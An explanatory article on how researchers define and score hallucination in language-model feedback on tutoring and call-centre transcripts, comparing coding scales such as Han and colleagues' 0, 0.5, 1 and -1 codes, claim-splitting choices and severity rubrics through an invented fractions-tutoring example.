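# Measuring hallucination in feedback that language models write about human transcripts

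## What does it mean for feedback on a transcript to be hallucinated?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a transcript of people talking and assess one of the speakers. Schools and employers use them this way for tutoring sessions, lessons and customer calls. The feedback can be a score, a comment, or a score with a comment explaining it. Sometimes it describes events that did not happen, or credits one speaker with what the other did. Researchers call this hallucination, and they usually define a hallucination as a statement in the feedback that the transcript contradicts or does not support. The main difficulty is applying those two conditions to comments on human behaviour.

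### Who uses such feedback, and what a false comment can do

*Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,030 volunteer tutors on Schoolhouse.world, a free online platform where most tutors are high school students. For tutors assigned to receive feedback, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read the transcript of a session and wrote one to three suggestions for the next one. The researchers interviewed 17 of these tutors, and 11 remembered acting on the suggestions. Three independently said they had stopped asking whether anyone had questions and begun asking what questions the learners had. The model's prompt had specified that wording, so one can trace the advice from the prompt, through the feedback, to the tutors' speech. A false comment in the feedback could also change what tutors say to learners.

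*EducaSim* (2026) describes a system in which teachers in training practise on simulated students and a language model then comments on the transcript.

The stakes are more direct at work. Amazon's cloud division sells call-centre software that uses generative AI to fill in and submit evaluations of staff. The software also gives a justification for each evaluation and points to specific moments in the call, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now automates agent performance evaluations using generative AI* (2024). In Britain, Co-op Legal Services uses AI from OpenAI to score its staff's calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). The firm rejects the charge that this is "oppressive and dystopian", according to Rose's *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (2026).

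Union representatives at British call centres told Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, that scores from sentiment analysis, software that rates the feeling in a conversation, can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. Some workers had seen their scores drop without explanation. Employees at some of the call centres can ask a manager to review a badly scored call, but at others a review is hard to get. These interviews show that automated assessments can substantially affect pay, but they don't establish how often hallucination is the cause, since a sentiment score is not a written comment and an unexplained drop is not proof of an error.

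Jia, Cui and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments* that hallucinated feedback can lead students to believe false things and can weaken their motivation. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) adds that it can shape how students understand their own performance. Both works concern feedback on written assignments and give these harms as reasons for caution, without measuring them. When the feedback is on a transcript, the person assessed was present and may recognise a false comment at once, but a supervisor who reads only the evaluation cannot check it against memory.

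### An example in five lines

A short invented transcript helps illustrate the definitions. In line 1, a tutor asks, "What is 3/4 plus 1/8?" In line 2, the student answers, "Four twelfths," which is the result of adding the numerators and denominators separately. In line 3, the tutor says, "Not quite. What size pieces do we need?" In line 4, the student replies, "Eighths? So seven eighths." The tutor ends in line 5 with, "Yes. You kept at it."

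A language model then makes four comments:

- (a) the tutor praised the student's persistence;
- (b) the tutor supplied the common denominator;
- (c) the tutor ignored the student's frustration;
- (d) the tutor should ask for an explanation next time.

The transcript is the *source*, the text that the feedback is about. A *claim* is the smallest statement in the feedback that a reader can check on its own. Comments (a) and (b) make one claim each. Comment (c) makes two, that the student was frustrated and that the tutor took no notice. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) points out that whoever designs an evaluation has to decide how to split comments into claims, and adds that the split should preserve hedges, so that "probably frustrated" does not become "frustrated".

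### Faithfulness and factuality

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which reviews work on summaries, translations, dialogue and other machine-written text, gives the usual definition of hallucination: generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". *Faithfulness* (agreement with the source) is separate from *factuality* (agreement with the world).

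Whether a comment is faithful to the transcript is separate from whether the math in it is correct. If the model reports that the student first answered four twelfths, the report is faithful, although four twelfths is the wrong sum. If it reports that the tutor explained why three quarters equals six eighths, the arithmetic is right, but the report is unfaithful because the tutor never explained this. Jia and colleagues found a subtler case in feedback on student project reports. A model advised a student to show the program code in a larger font. The font really was small, but the model had received only the report's plain text, which doesn't include type size. Jia and colleagues counted the remark as a hallucination that happened to be true. A comment on a tutor's warm tone of voice would also be a hallucination if the model had received only the words, even if the tutor did sound warm.

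Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. For example, a summary says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021 when the article says 2019. An *extrinsic* hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, as when a summary of the same article adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. The addition may be true, but nobody can tell from the article.

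Researchers already disagreed about whether true additions are a fault when Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of news stories in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One of their systems added the correct year, 2016, to a summary of an article on the London mayoral election that did not mention the year. They argued that such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and fit the article and the background knowledge around it, though more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong. This argument is weaker when the text is about what one person did in one conversation. A model can learn the year of a London mayoral election from its training data, but not what a particular tutor did last Tuesday. If the transcript does not support a claim about the session, the model normally has nothing else to base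 it on.

### Kinds of statement in feedback

Statements in feedback need different kinds of checks. Some depend on a *rubric*, the list of skills or qualities on which the person is assessed.

| Kind of statement | Example from the fractions session | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | In line 5 the tutor said, "You kept at it." | The words and the speaker in that line |
| Report of an event | The tutor praised persistence. | A passage in which the event occurs |
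| Claim that something did not happen | The tutor never asked a second question. | Every line; one counterexample (here line 3) refutes it |
| Interpretation | The student was unsure in line 4. | What a reader can fairly infer from the words |
| Verdict of quality | The tutor handled the error well. | The relevant lines and the standard in the rubric |
| Suggestion | Ask for an explanation next time. | Nothing, unless the suggestion presupposes something about the session |

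Quotations are the easiest part of feedback to check, but feedback can quote a transcript accurately and still interpret it in a doubtful way. Wang and Demszky (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?*, had ChatGPT pick out good and bad moments in elementary mathematics lessons and give a line number, the teacher's words and a reason for each. In one case the model correctly quoted a teacher who said "We're doing something different now" and wrote, as a criticism, that the teacher had changed the topic without context or explanation. But in the same turn the teacher had called for everyone's attention and asked the class the new question.

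Claims that something did not happen take a lot of work to check, because the checker has to read the whole transcript, which can cover an hour-long lesson. Such claims can also easily be unfair. Jia and colleagues give the example of feedback that tells a student their report lacks a test plan when the student has supplied one.

Interpretations concern motives, feelings and causes, which a transcript can only imply. An interpretation is not a hallucination just because the transcript doesn't state it outright. Maynez and colleagues don't count anything a reader can infer from the source as hallucination, and the question mark after "Eighths", for example, is fair evidence of uncertainty. The limits of inference are less clear. Wang and Demszky remark that the "true" interpretation is not obvious in feedback to teachers, since even human observers can differ somewhat over a teacher's intentions.

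A model can correctly identify what happened in a transcript and still misjudge how well it was done, because judging quality also requires a standard. *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (2025) measures the two steps separately on 50 transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Five models detected tutors' praise with 94–98% accuracy and students' errors with 82–88% accuracy. Their judgments of how well the tutor had acted matched human judgments 83–89% of the time for praise and 73–77% of the time for errors.

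Suggestions for the next session often assume something about this one, and the assumption can be false. Telling a tutor to "start asking for explanations", for example, implies that the tutor has not been asking for them. In Wang and Demszky's study, mathematics teachers rated 36 of ChatGPT's suggestions and found that 82% recommended something the teacher was already doing in the transcript. They recorded this as a lack of novelty and rated most of the suggestions as faithful. By contrast, when a model advised a student to add a table of contents to a report that already had one, Jia and colleagues labelled the advice an intrinsic hallucination. Their choice seems better wherever the wording clearly implies an omission. Because the two studies classify this fault differently, their figures for faithfulness do not cover the same errors.

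### The four comments classified

Comment (a) describes an event, and line 5 supports it. Calling "You kept at it" praise for persistence requires a small inference of the kind Maynez and colleagues allow.

Comment (b) also reports an event, and it is an intrinsic hallucination because the transcript contradicts it. The tutor asked what size of pieces they needed, and it was the student who named eighths.

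Comment (c) is harder to classify because it assumes that the student was frustrated. Even the opposite comment, that the tutor did not ignore the student's frustration, would assume this. The student gives a wrong answer and then a hesitant right one, but the words neither show frustration nor rule it out. The comment is therefore an extrinsic hallucination under Ji and colleagues' definitions.

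*Improving Assessment of Tutoring Practices using Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case similar to comment (c). The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to assess tutors on skills including how they respond to students' negative self-talk. The model wrote that a tutor "did not respond to negative self-talk". This was literally true, because the student had not engaged in any, but the researchers' coder marked it as a hallucination because it implied that the tutor had ignored something that needed a response. The case differs from comment (c) in that negative self-talk is expressed in words, so a full transcript without any is good evidence that there was none, whereas a student can be frustrated without saying so.

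In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the difference depends on what an evaluation takes as its reference for truth. The evaluation must state this reference, and each claim is then true, false or unknown against it. If the evaluation treats the transcript as a complete record of the session, including feelings, the claim that the student was frustrated is false. If it treats the transcript as a record of only the words, the claim is unknown. Liu and colleagues do not automatically count unknown claims as hallucinations, but the usual definition does. Two careful raters could therefore disagree about comment (c) even if they agree on everything that was said in the session.

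The meanings of these labels have also changed. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use "intrinsic" for anything that the input contradicts or fails to support, and reserve "extrinsic" for content that is inconsistent with the model's training data. By this definition, comment (c) is intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces this change and adopts the newer sense. A rate of "intrinsic hallucination" in recent work may therefore include errors that an older study would have called extrinsic. Here the terms have the older meanings, from Ji and colleagues.

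Comment (d) is a suggestion, and it is not hallucinated, whether or not the advice is good. At most, it presupposes that the tutor did not ask for an explanation this time. That is correct, because the tutor asks for the size of the pieces in line 3 and accepts the answer in line 5 without asking how the student got there.

Together, the four comments make a piece of feedback that is partly sound. It would score 0.5, for partial hallucination, on the scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 that Han and colleagues used. It would count as hallucinated under the rule of Liu and colleagues, by which one false claim is enough, though there are objections to such a blunt verdict.

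### A wrong score and a hallucinated reason

Feedback that contains a score can also misapply the rubric, which is a separate error from hallucination. Suppose a rubric gives 1 if the tutor praised effort and 0 if not, and the tutor said "You kept at it," so the correct score is 1. A model that gives 0 and explains that the tutor said only "You kept at it" has described the session accurately but misapplied the rubric. A model that gives 1 because the tutor "praised the student for drawing a diagram," which never happened, has reached the correct score with a hallucinated reason.

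A score alone makes no claim about what happened, so the transcript can't contradict it. The usual test is to compare it with trained people's scores. When Wang and Demszky did this for seven rubric items, ChatGPT's scores had almost no correlation with the human scores on most items. The highest correlation was 0.35 for behaviour management, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. ChatGPT tended to give the same score on an item whichever lesson it had read. Such scores are badly grounded in the transcript, but a count of hallucinated statements would not include them.

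Han and colleagues recorded correctness and hallucination separately for each tutoring skill, and looked for output that was both correct and free of hallucination. The study was preliminary, with five transcripts and a single coder. The coder judged the correctness of the score and the written feedback together, so the results do not show how often the score alone was wrong.

A score can be correct and the reason given for it accurate even if the reason had nothing to do with the score. Some researchers call a reason "faithful" when it is connected to the score, which is different from agreeing with the source. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested this connection on classroom transcripts in *From Scoring to Explanations*. They asked language models to score a lesson segment and list the ten sentences that mattered most to the score, then deleted those sentences one by one and had the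 models score the segment again. The deletions had limited and inconsistent effects. The study also applied SHAP, a statistical method that estimates how much each part of a text contributes to a prediction, to smaller, specially trained models. Deleting the sentences SHAP picked generally changed those models' scores more. The language models only listed sentences and wrote no comments, so the result is only indirect evidence about written reasons. It still matters to anyone who wants to contest an assessment, which Bueno and colleagues argue teachers must be able to do. For example, the tutor in the fractions session could get comment (b) withdrawn by pointing to line 4, but the score might not change.

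## How does a scale with a partly hallucinated level work?

The scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 comes from a preliminary study that Han and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented in February 2024. A rater can use 0.5 to record that one piece of feedback contains both sound and hallucinated statements. A fourth code, -1, marks cases where the model failed to write feedback.

### The transcripts and the prompts

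The transcripts came from online mathematics sessions for American students in grades 6 to 8. In each session of about 30 minutes, a novice tutor moved among three to five video rooms, each with one student. Whisper, a speech-recognition program from OpenAI, transcribed the recordings. Han and colleagues picked five transcripts at random. In them, a tutor helps five students with basic arithmetic.

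GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo assessed the tutor on five principles of social and emotional support. The tutor should praise effort rather than right answers, encourage students to value the process of learning, and guide them to find their own mistakes instead of pointing them out. When a student says something like "I can't do this", the tutor should acknowledge the feeling and build the student's confidence. The fifth principle is to motivate students, for example by rewarding hard work with time to talk about their interests.

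The models had to give a score and back it with evidence from the dialogue. The four prompts tested differ in the steps they require and in the score range. The costs are for one assessment of a lesson.

| Prompt | What the model has to do | Score | Cost, GPT-3.5 | Cost, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, type I | Give a score, then briefly explain it | 0 or 1 | $0.100 | $1.035 |
| Zero-shot, type II | Find correct and incorrect uses of the practice, quote them, then score | 0 to 5 | $0.014 | $0.188 |
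| Tree of Thought | Score, list the criteria met and not met, then score again with evidence | 0 to 5, then 0 or 1 | $0.013 | $0.137 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | Collect the tutor's sentences that bear on each criterion, then score | 0 to 5 | $0.008 | $0.137 |

"Zero-shot" means the prompt contains no worked examples. In the RAG version, a program first searches a database of transcripts and tutoring principles for the passages most relevant to the assessment, and the model then uses those passages. If the models wrote one piece of feedback on each principle for each transcript, they wrote 25 pieces for each combination of model and prompt, or 200 in total.

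### Two codes for each piece of feedback

One person read the feedback against the transcripts and gave it two codes, one for hallucination and one for correctness. The hallucination code is 0 for none, 0.5 for a mix of hallucinated and sound information, 1 if the whole response is hallucinated, and -1 if the model generated nothing on that principle. The correctness code is 1 for a correct assessment, 0 for an incorrect one, and -1 for nothing generated, so a 1 is good for correctness but bad for hallucination.

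Three correctness codes and four hallucination codes make twelve pairs, but only seven can occur, because both codes must be -1 when there is no feedback. The invented examples below concern praise for effort in the fractions session, where the tutor's last words were "You kept at it" and the right score is 1.

| Correctness | Hallucination | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Score 1: "The tutor said, 'You kept at it.'" | Right score, sound reason |
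| 1 | 0.5 | Score 1: "The tutor said, 'You kept at it,' and praised the student for trying a second method." | Right score, partly hallucinated reason |
| 1 | 1 | Score 1: "The tutor praised the student for trying a second method." | Right score, wholly hallucinated reason |
| 0 | 0 | Score 0: "The tutor said only, 'You kept at it.'" | The model misapplied the rubric to real events |
| 0 | 0.5 | Score 0: "The tutor said, 'You kept at it,' but called the student careless." | Wrong score, partly hallucinated reason |
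| 0 | 1 | Score 0: "The tutor called the student careless." | Wrong score, wholly hallucinated reason |
| -1 | -1 | No feedback on praise | Nothing to judge |

The second and third rows depend on how the coder understands correctness. Han and colleagues give no rule for a right score with a false reason. A strict coder might call such an assessment incorrect, which would leave those two rows empty. For the prompts with scores from 0 to 5, Han and colleagues also don't say whether a 3 counts as incorrect when the coder would have given a 4.

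### What the study found

With GPT-3.5, only the RAG prompt showed promise for producing feedback that was both correct and free of hallucination, and the other three prompts failed. GPT-4 produced such feedback more often, and did best with RAG and the first zero-shot prompt. Han and colleagues show these results in a chart and discuss them without counts or percentages. They recommend RAG as the most cost-efficient choice, although with GPT-4 it cost the same as Tree of Thought.

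Newer models have replaced both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the study doesn't show how often current models hallucinate. It was also too small to estimate a rate even for the models it used. With 25 pieces of feedback for each pairing, a single piece changes the result by four percentage points. Even if all 25 had been free of hallucination, the true rate could still be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level, and the real uncertainty would be greater because the 25 pieces come from only five transcripts. Han and colleagues note that the reliability of the codes is unknown because only one person did the coding, and they planned to use several coders later.

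The comparison between prompts is more useful because the model and the transcripts stayed the same while the prompt changed. It suggests that the prompt can make a large difference to whether feedback is sound, but it doesn't show that retrieval caused the difference. The RAG prompt also asks for the tutor's own sentences, and a model has less room to invent when it copies sentences than when it explains a score in its own words. But the second zero-shot prompt asks for quotations too, and it failed with GPT-3.5, so quoting can't be the whole explanation.

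### Coding the fractions comments

The four comments on the fractions session, taken as one piece of feedback, show how a coder arrives at 0.5. The comments were that the tutor (a) praised the student's persistence, (b) supplied the common denominator, (c) ignored the student's frustration, and (d) should ask for an explanation next time.

1. Did the model write anything? It did, which rules out -1.
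2. Is anything hallucinated? Comment (b) is, which rules out 0.
3. Is anything sound? Comment (a) is, which rules out 1 and leaves only 0.5.

The coder doesn't have to decide whether comment (c), the doubtful one, is hallucinated, because one clear hallucination and one clear truth are enough to determine the code. This makes the scale quick to use on mixed feedback. If all the other comments were sound, the doubtful one alone would decide between 0 and 0.5.

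The result also depends on how much text gets one code. Han and colleagues coded each principle separately, so comment (a) would stand alone under praise and get 0. Comment (c) fits best under negative self-talk and would get 1 on the usual definition of hallucination. Comments (b) and (d) both concern how the tutor handled the error, so they would share a code. That code would be 0.5 if a reasonable suggestion counts as sound information and 1 if it doesn't, and the study's definition of partial hallucination doesn't specify which is correct.

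### What 0.5 covers

The middle code separates partly true feedback from feedback that is entirely invented. A yes-or-no rule does not make this distinction. *Dean of LLM Tutors*, which concerns feedback on written assignments, labels hallucinations by whether they conflict with the input, the context or the facts. Its safety score depends on the share of feedback with at least one of these labels, so a long comment with one false sentence counts as much as a comment with nothing true in it.

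The 0.5 level is very broad. A ten-sentence comment gets 0.5 whether one sentence is hallucinated or nine are. Han and colleagues set no threshold within the level, and assigning it the value 0.5 doesn't make it a true midpoint.

The code also doesn't record whether the hallucinated part affected the assessment. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* counts this separately. Two experts checked a random tenth of the reports that Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, had written from transcripts of interviews about symptoms. They judged that 93.3% of the reports fully represented what was in the transcript, 5.6% had minor inaccuracies and 1.0% had moderate ones. In 2.7% of reports, invented content had affected the score. Usually the model had used wording from the scoring guidance to say that a symptom was distressing or disrupted daily life, which the person had not reported.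 Han and colleagues' codes would give 0.5 both to a report with one such sentence and to a report with a harmless slip.

Averages can hide how much of the feedback falls in the middle. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of how AI tutors respond to students who are upset or refuse to work, has a comparable three-point scale. Language models turned published case studies into test dialogues, and 12 students judged whether the models' output was grounded in the case studies, answering No (1), Partly (2) or Yes (3). For the evidence the models extracted, the mean was 2.42 and the standard deviation 0.56.

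On a three-point scale, the mean (2.42) and standard deviation (0.56) determine the approximate share of each answer. Let *n*, *p* and *y* be the shares of No, Partly and Yes. The mean is 2 + *y* − *n*, so *y* − *n* = 0.42. The variance is *y* + *n* − 0.42², and it equals 0.56², so *y* + *n* is about 0.49. That leaves *p* at about 0.51, with *y* near 0.45 and *n* near 0.04. About half the answers were therefore "Partly", which is hard to guess from the mean alone. Publishing the share at each level would show this directly.

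### Why missing feedback needs its own count

The code -1 marks missing feedback, but it looks like a quantity. Suppose a model has to write ten pieces of feedback and a coder gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, -1 and -1. The mean of all ten codes is 0.1, which looks like very little hallucination. But only eight pieces of feedback exist, and the mean of their codes is 0.375.

Han and colleagues report no such average, but if someone averages their codes, each missing piece lowers the apparent level of hallucination by more than a faultless piece would. The second row below shows what happens if the model also fails to write two of the four sound pieces.

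| Codes | Mean of all ten | Mean of the feedback that exists | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, -1, -1 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 2 of 10 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1, -1 | -0.1 | 0.5 | 4 of 10 |

The model has become less useful, and a larger share of what it writes is hallucinated, yet the plain mean has improved. The mean is now below zero, which is impossible for a real level of hallucination. The correctness codes have the opposite problem, because a missing assessment lowers the average more than a wrong one does.

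Leaving out the missing pieces corrects the arithmetic but can still mislead. A model might write nothing in the cases where it would otherwise have hallucinated, which would make its mean look better. In the first row, the mean of all ten pieces would have been 0.3 if both missing pieces had been sound and 0.5 if both had been wholly hallucinated. A fair report of that row would list four sound pieces, two partly hallucinated, two wholly hallucinated and two missing.

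Letters are safer than numbers for this purpose because nobody can average letters by accident. *Trial Files*, which evaluates a language model's summaries of clinical trials, reports a check of 30 summaries on seven items, such as the sample size and the treatment. The annotator marked each item Y if it was hallucinated, N if it was sound and NA if the summary lacked it. The annotator also wrote N when a summary correctly stated that the trial's abstract did not report an item. The same distinction matters for tutoring, since a rater can check the claim "the student made no errors" but has nothing to check in an empty field.

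A separate accuracy check in *Trial Files* counts an item as accurate only if it is present and correct, so a missing item lowers the accuracy result. Both choices are reasonable, because an empty field contains no hallucination but is still a failure for someone who needed the information.

Han and colleagues assign -1 only when the model writes nothing on a principle. They have no hallucination code for feedback that addresses a principle but leaves out something important. The experts in the psychosis study counted such omissions separately from inaccuracies, and found moderate ones in 0.8% of reports and minor ones in 1.0%. In one example of a moderate omission, the model had left out a discussion of drug use connected with the start of symptoms.

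### When the occasion for a skill never arose

A tutor can't respond well or badly to negative self-talk if the student never engages in any. Han and colleagues' first zero-shot prompt allowed only two scores, 1 for correct use of a practice and 0 for incorrect use. Their Tree of Thought prompt told the model to give 0 to a tutor who showed no evidence of a skill. Neither prompt had a separate score for a situation that did not come up, which may have encouraged comments such as GPT-3.5's that a tutor had failed to respond to negative self-talk.

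The same group met the problem in a larger set of transcripts when Kakarla, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Tutors' Performance in Reacting to Students*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assess how tutors reacted to mathematical errors in 50 real dialogues. When the student had made no error, GPT-3.5 recognised this 54% of the time and GPT-4 63%. GPT-4 tended to infer an error when a student was only unsure, for example when one asked, "Divided by what?" The researchers then evaluated the models' judgments of the tutor only where the model and the human grader agreed that there had been an error, which left 17 dialogues for GPT-3.5 and 23 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on all five criteria, but the comparison is uncertain because the two models were evaluated on different sets of dialogues. The researchers suggested having the model check first whether an error had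 occurred.

The group adopted this order in *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues*, where a filter question (did the student make an error?) comes before the question about the tutor's response. The code -1 now means that the situation did not arise. A model earns two points for a transcript if it agrees with the human coder on both questions, and one point if it agrees only on the filter. It also earns two points if the model and the coder both answer the filter with -1, because the second question then does not apply.

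This scoring can make a model look better at judging tutors than it is. The human coders found praise in 44% of the 50 transcripts and errors in 50%. A model that answered every filter question correctly but then misjudged every tutor would therefore still earn about 78 of 100 points for praise and 75 for errors. The models' published figures for judging quality are only 5 to 11 points higher for praise and about the same for errors. If the researchers calculated those figures from these points, as their description suggests, much of the apparent agreement about quality is agreement about whether there was anything to judge.

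The group used -1, 0 and 1 again in 2025, this time to rate tutors' strategies. In *Toward Automated Qualitative Analysis*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues had four people label nine transcripts of English lessons held in an online chatroom. A strategy got 1 if the tutor used it as desired, 0 if the tutor used it badly and -1 if it did not apply. They then tested whether GPT-3.5 could assign the same labels. Its recall, the share of cases that it correctly identified, was between 0.327 and 0.432 for the five strategies. If these figures are averages over the three labels, the model did little or no better on some strategies than a program that always gave the same label, which would score 0.333.

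In Han and colleagues' data, -1 means that the model failed to comment on a skill, while in Gu and colleagues' data it means that the lesson did not need the skill. Anyone who combines the two sets of codes would treat a model's failure to comment as a finding that the skill was not needed. An evaluation of written feedback needs a separate code for each case, since a model can also fail to comment on a skill that the session needed.

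More recent work also reports whether there was an opportunity to use a skill separately from how well the skill was used. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (Thomas, Kamikazi and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to assess sessions by 86 college students who tutored middle-school mathematics. In response to one prompt, the model judges whether there was an opportunity to use a skill. If there was, it responds to a second prompt with a score of 0 or 1 and a short piece of evidence from the transcript. After training, tutors met such opportunities more often (68.9% of the time, up from 61.1%) and used them slightly better (68.1%, up from 65.5%), two changes that a single score would have mixed together.

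Thomas and colleagues checked the model against two researchers on 10 transcripts. They compared the scores for opportunity and quality but did not code the evidence for hallucination. A correct score supported by an invented quotation would therefore pass their check, although Han and colleagues' hallucination code would have recorded the invented quotation.

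## How else can the degree of hallucination be scored?

Han and colleagues' code of 0.5 shows that a piece of feedback is mixed, but not how much of it is false or how much the false part matters. Other scales are designed to measure one or both. Some give the share of sentences or claims that are false, some describe several levels in words, and others use readers' ratings of how reliable the text seemed. The same comment can be rated nearly sound on one scale and badly hallucinated on another.

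Two invented comments help to compare the scales. The first is the feedback on the fractions session. It says that the tutor (a) praised the student's persistence, (b) supplied the common denominator, (c) ignored the student's frustration, and (d) should ask for an explanation next time. The transcript supports (a), contradicts (b) and does not support (c), while (d) is a suggestion. The second comment makes ten claims about a longer session, and the transcript supports nine of them.

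### How much of the comment is false

The simplest rule marks feedback as hallucinated if it contains any error. Both comments get 1 under this rule, and both get 0.5 under Han and colleagues' code. A share tells them apart. The ten-claim comment scores 1/10, while the fractions comment scores 2/3 if a rater counts only the three statements that a reader can check. But other ways of counting give other results for the fractions comment:

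| How the rater counts | Hallucinated share |
|---|---|
| (a), (b) and (c) are one claim each, and (d) does not count | 2/3 |
| The suggestion (d) counts as a fourth statement | 2/4 |
| (c) is two unsupported claims (the student was frustrated; the tutor took no notice), and (d) does not count | 3/4 |
| (c) is unknown, not hallucinated, and (d) does not count | 1/3 |

Each of these choices is defensible. The last follows Liu and colleagues, who do not automatically treat unknown claims as hallucinations. Reiter notes in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* that the number of hallucinations in a text can depend on how one analyses it.

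*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) describes FActScore, a method that breaks a text into "atomic facts" and checks each one against a knowledge base. For feedback on a session, the transcript would replace the knowledge base, but someone would still have to decide what counts as one fact. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) count sentences instead, because they consider the boundary between facts too fuzzy.

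Sentences are easier to count, but one sentence can hold several facts. In one of Jing and colleagues' examples, a summary gives the total charge for a booking as 899.50 Canadian dollars when the right figure is 1,078.84. The sentence is wrong about the amount but right that there was a charge, what it was for and its currency. If every sentence in a summary has one such error, Jing and colleagues treat the summary as 100% hallucinated, although much of the content is correct. The share of hallucinated sentences also depends on punctuation. It is 1/1 if a model writes the four fractions comments as one long sentence and 2/4 if it writes them as four sentences.

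The any-error rule avoids these problems but penalises length. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a comment with three claims has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with ten claims has a 40% chance. A model could therefore lower its error rate just by writing less. The share of claims that are false has the opposite weakness, because a model can lower it by adding true but trivial claims, such as quotations of greetings.

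### Levels described in words

A rater can also judge the whole text at once and choose a level. Adhikary, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) did this in *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Summarizing Mental Health Counseling* for summaries of counselling sessions, which are not feedback but are also based on transcripts. They used 0 for "extensive hallucination observed", 1 for "minimal hallucination observed" and 2 for "no hallucination observed". A higher number is better on this scale but worse in Han and colleagues' code, where 0 is the best result.

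The sessions came from public platforms such as YouTube. Models summarised three aspects of each: the patient's symptoms and history, what the patient revealed when encouraged to talk, and the therapist's reflections. Five clinicians, each with more than ten years' experience, rated three models' summaries of 39 conversations. The figures below are the number of conversations rated at each level, averaged across the clinicians. The study's table labels them with a percent sign, but they are counts out of 39.

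| Model | None | Minimal | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 29.3 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| MentalLlama | 30.3 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| MentalBART | 29.7 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

All three models wrote summaries without hallucination for about three quarters of the conversations. MentalLlama had the fewest conversations with any hallucination (8.6), but MentalBART had the fewest with extensive hallucination (2.0). Which did better overall depends on how much weight minimal hallucination gets. If extensive counts as 1 and minimal as 0.5, MentalBART has a slightly lower total, 5.65 against 5.8. If minimal counts as 0.7, MentalLlama has the lower total, 6.9 against 7.1. These differences are too small to rank the models, but changing the weight could also reverse a ranking based on larger differences. The clinicians' ratings put the levels in order but don't show how far apart they are, so any average has to assume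 those distances.

The ten-claim comment fits "minimal" well. The fractions comment is probably "extensive", since two of its three checkable claims are hallucinated, but a rater might call two short false statements minimal. The study gives no threshold. A rule such as "extensive means at least half of the claims" would help, but raters would then have to count claims.

In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025) call some chatbot replies partly hallucinated and others fully hallucinated, but give no rule for telling them apart. They infer from high average scores on two automatic tests of consistency that hallucinations in Mandarin were mostly partial, and report that native speakers' judgments agreed. The averages alone can't show that the hallucinations were mostly partial, because a few fully hallucinated replies among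 many sound ones can produce the same average as a larger number of partly hallucinated replies.

### Amount and severity

A small error can do a lot of damage. Reiter gives the example of a program that summarises a medical consultation. If the summary falsely says that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas the same false claim about the patient's wife probably won't affect the patient's care. Reiter concludes that a system that hallucinates more often than another can still be preferable if fewer of its hallucinations are damaging.

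The one false claim in the ten-claim comment could likewise be that the tutor greeted the student by name or that the tutor called the student careless. The share of false claims is 1/10 either way, but only the second claim could harm the tutor's reputation.

Several fields therefore grade errors by their consequences. Reiter lists critical and non-critical errors in medical summaries, errors of low, medium and high business impact in tourism, and major, minor and neutral errors in a method for evaluating translations. Jing and colleagues, who work for the travel company Expedia, combine amount and harm in a single rubric of five levels:

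| Score | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Highly Accurate | The source confirms everything in the text |
| 4 | Very Accurate | The source confirms most of the information, and the exception is "one minor item" that wouldn't harm the reader's experience |
| 3 | Moderately Accurate | The source fails to confirm more than one piece of information, but no error would harm the reader's experience |
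| 2 | Somewhat Accurate | At least one piece of information is wrong and unconfirmed, and some or all of the errors would harm the reader's experience |
| 1 | Highly Inaccurate | The source fails to confirm most or all of the information, which is wrong and would harm the reader's experience |

This rubric separates the two versions of the ten-claim comment, giving a 4 to the one with the false greeting and a 2 to the one with the false insult. The fractions comment gets a 1 or a 2, because both of its hallucinations reflect badly on the tutor. This score also depends on how the rater splits the text. Two of three statements are hallucinated, which is "most" of them, if the rater ignores the suggestion, but only half are if the rater includes it.

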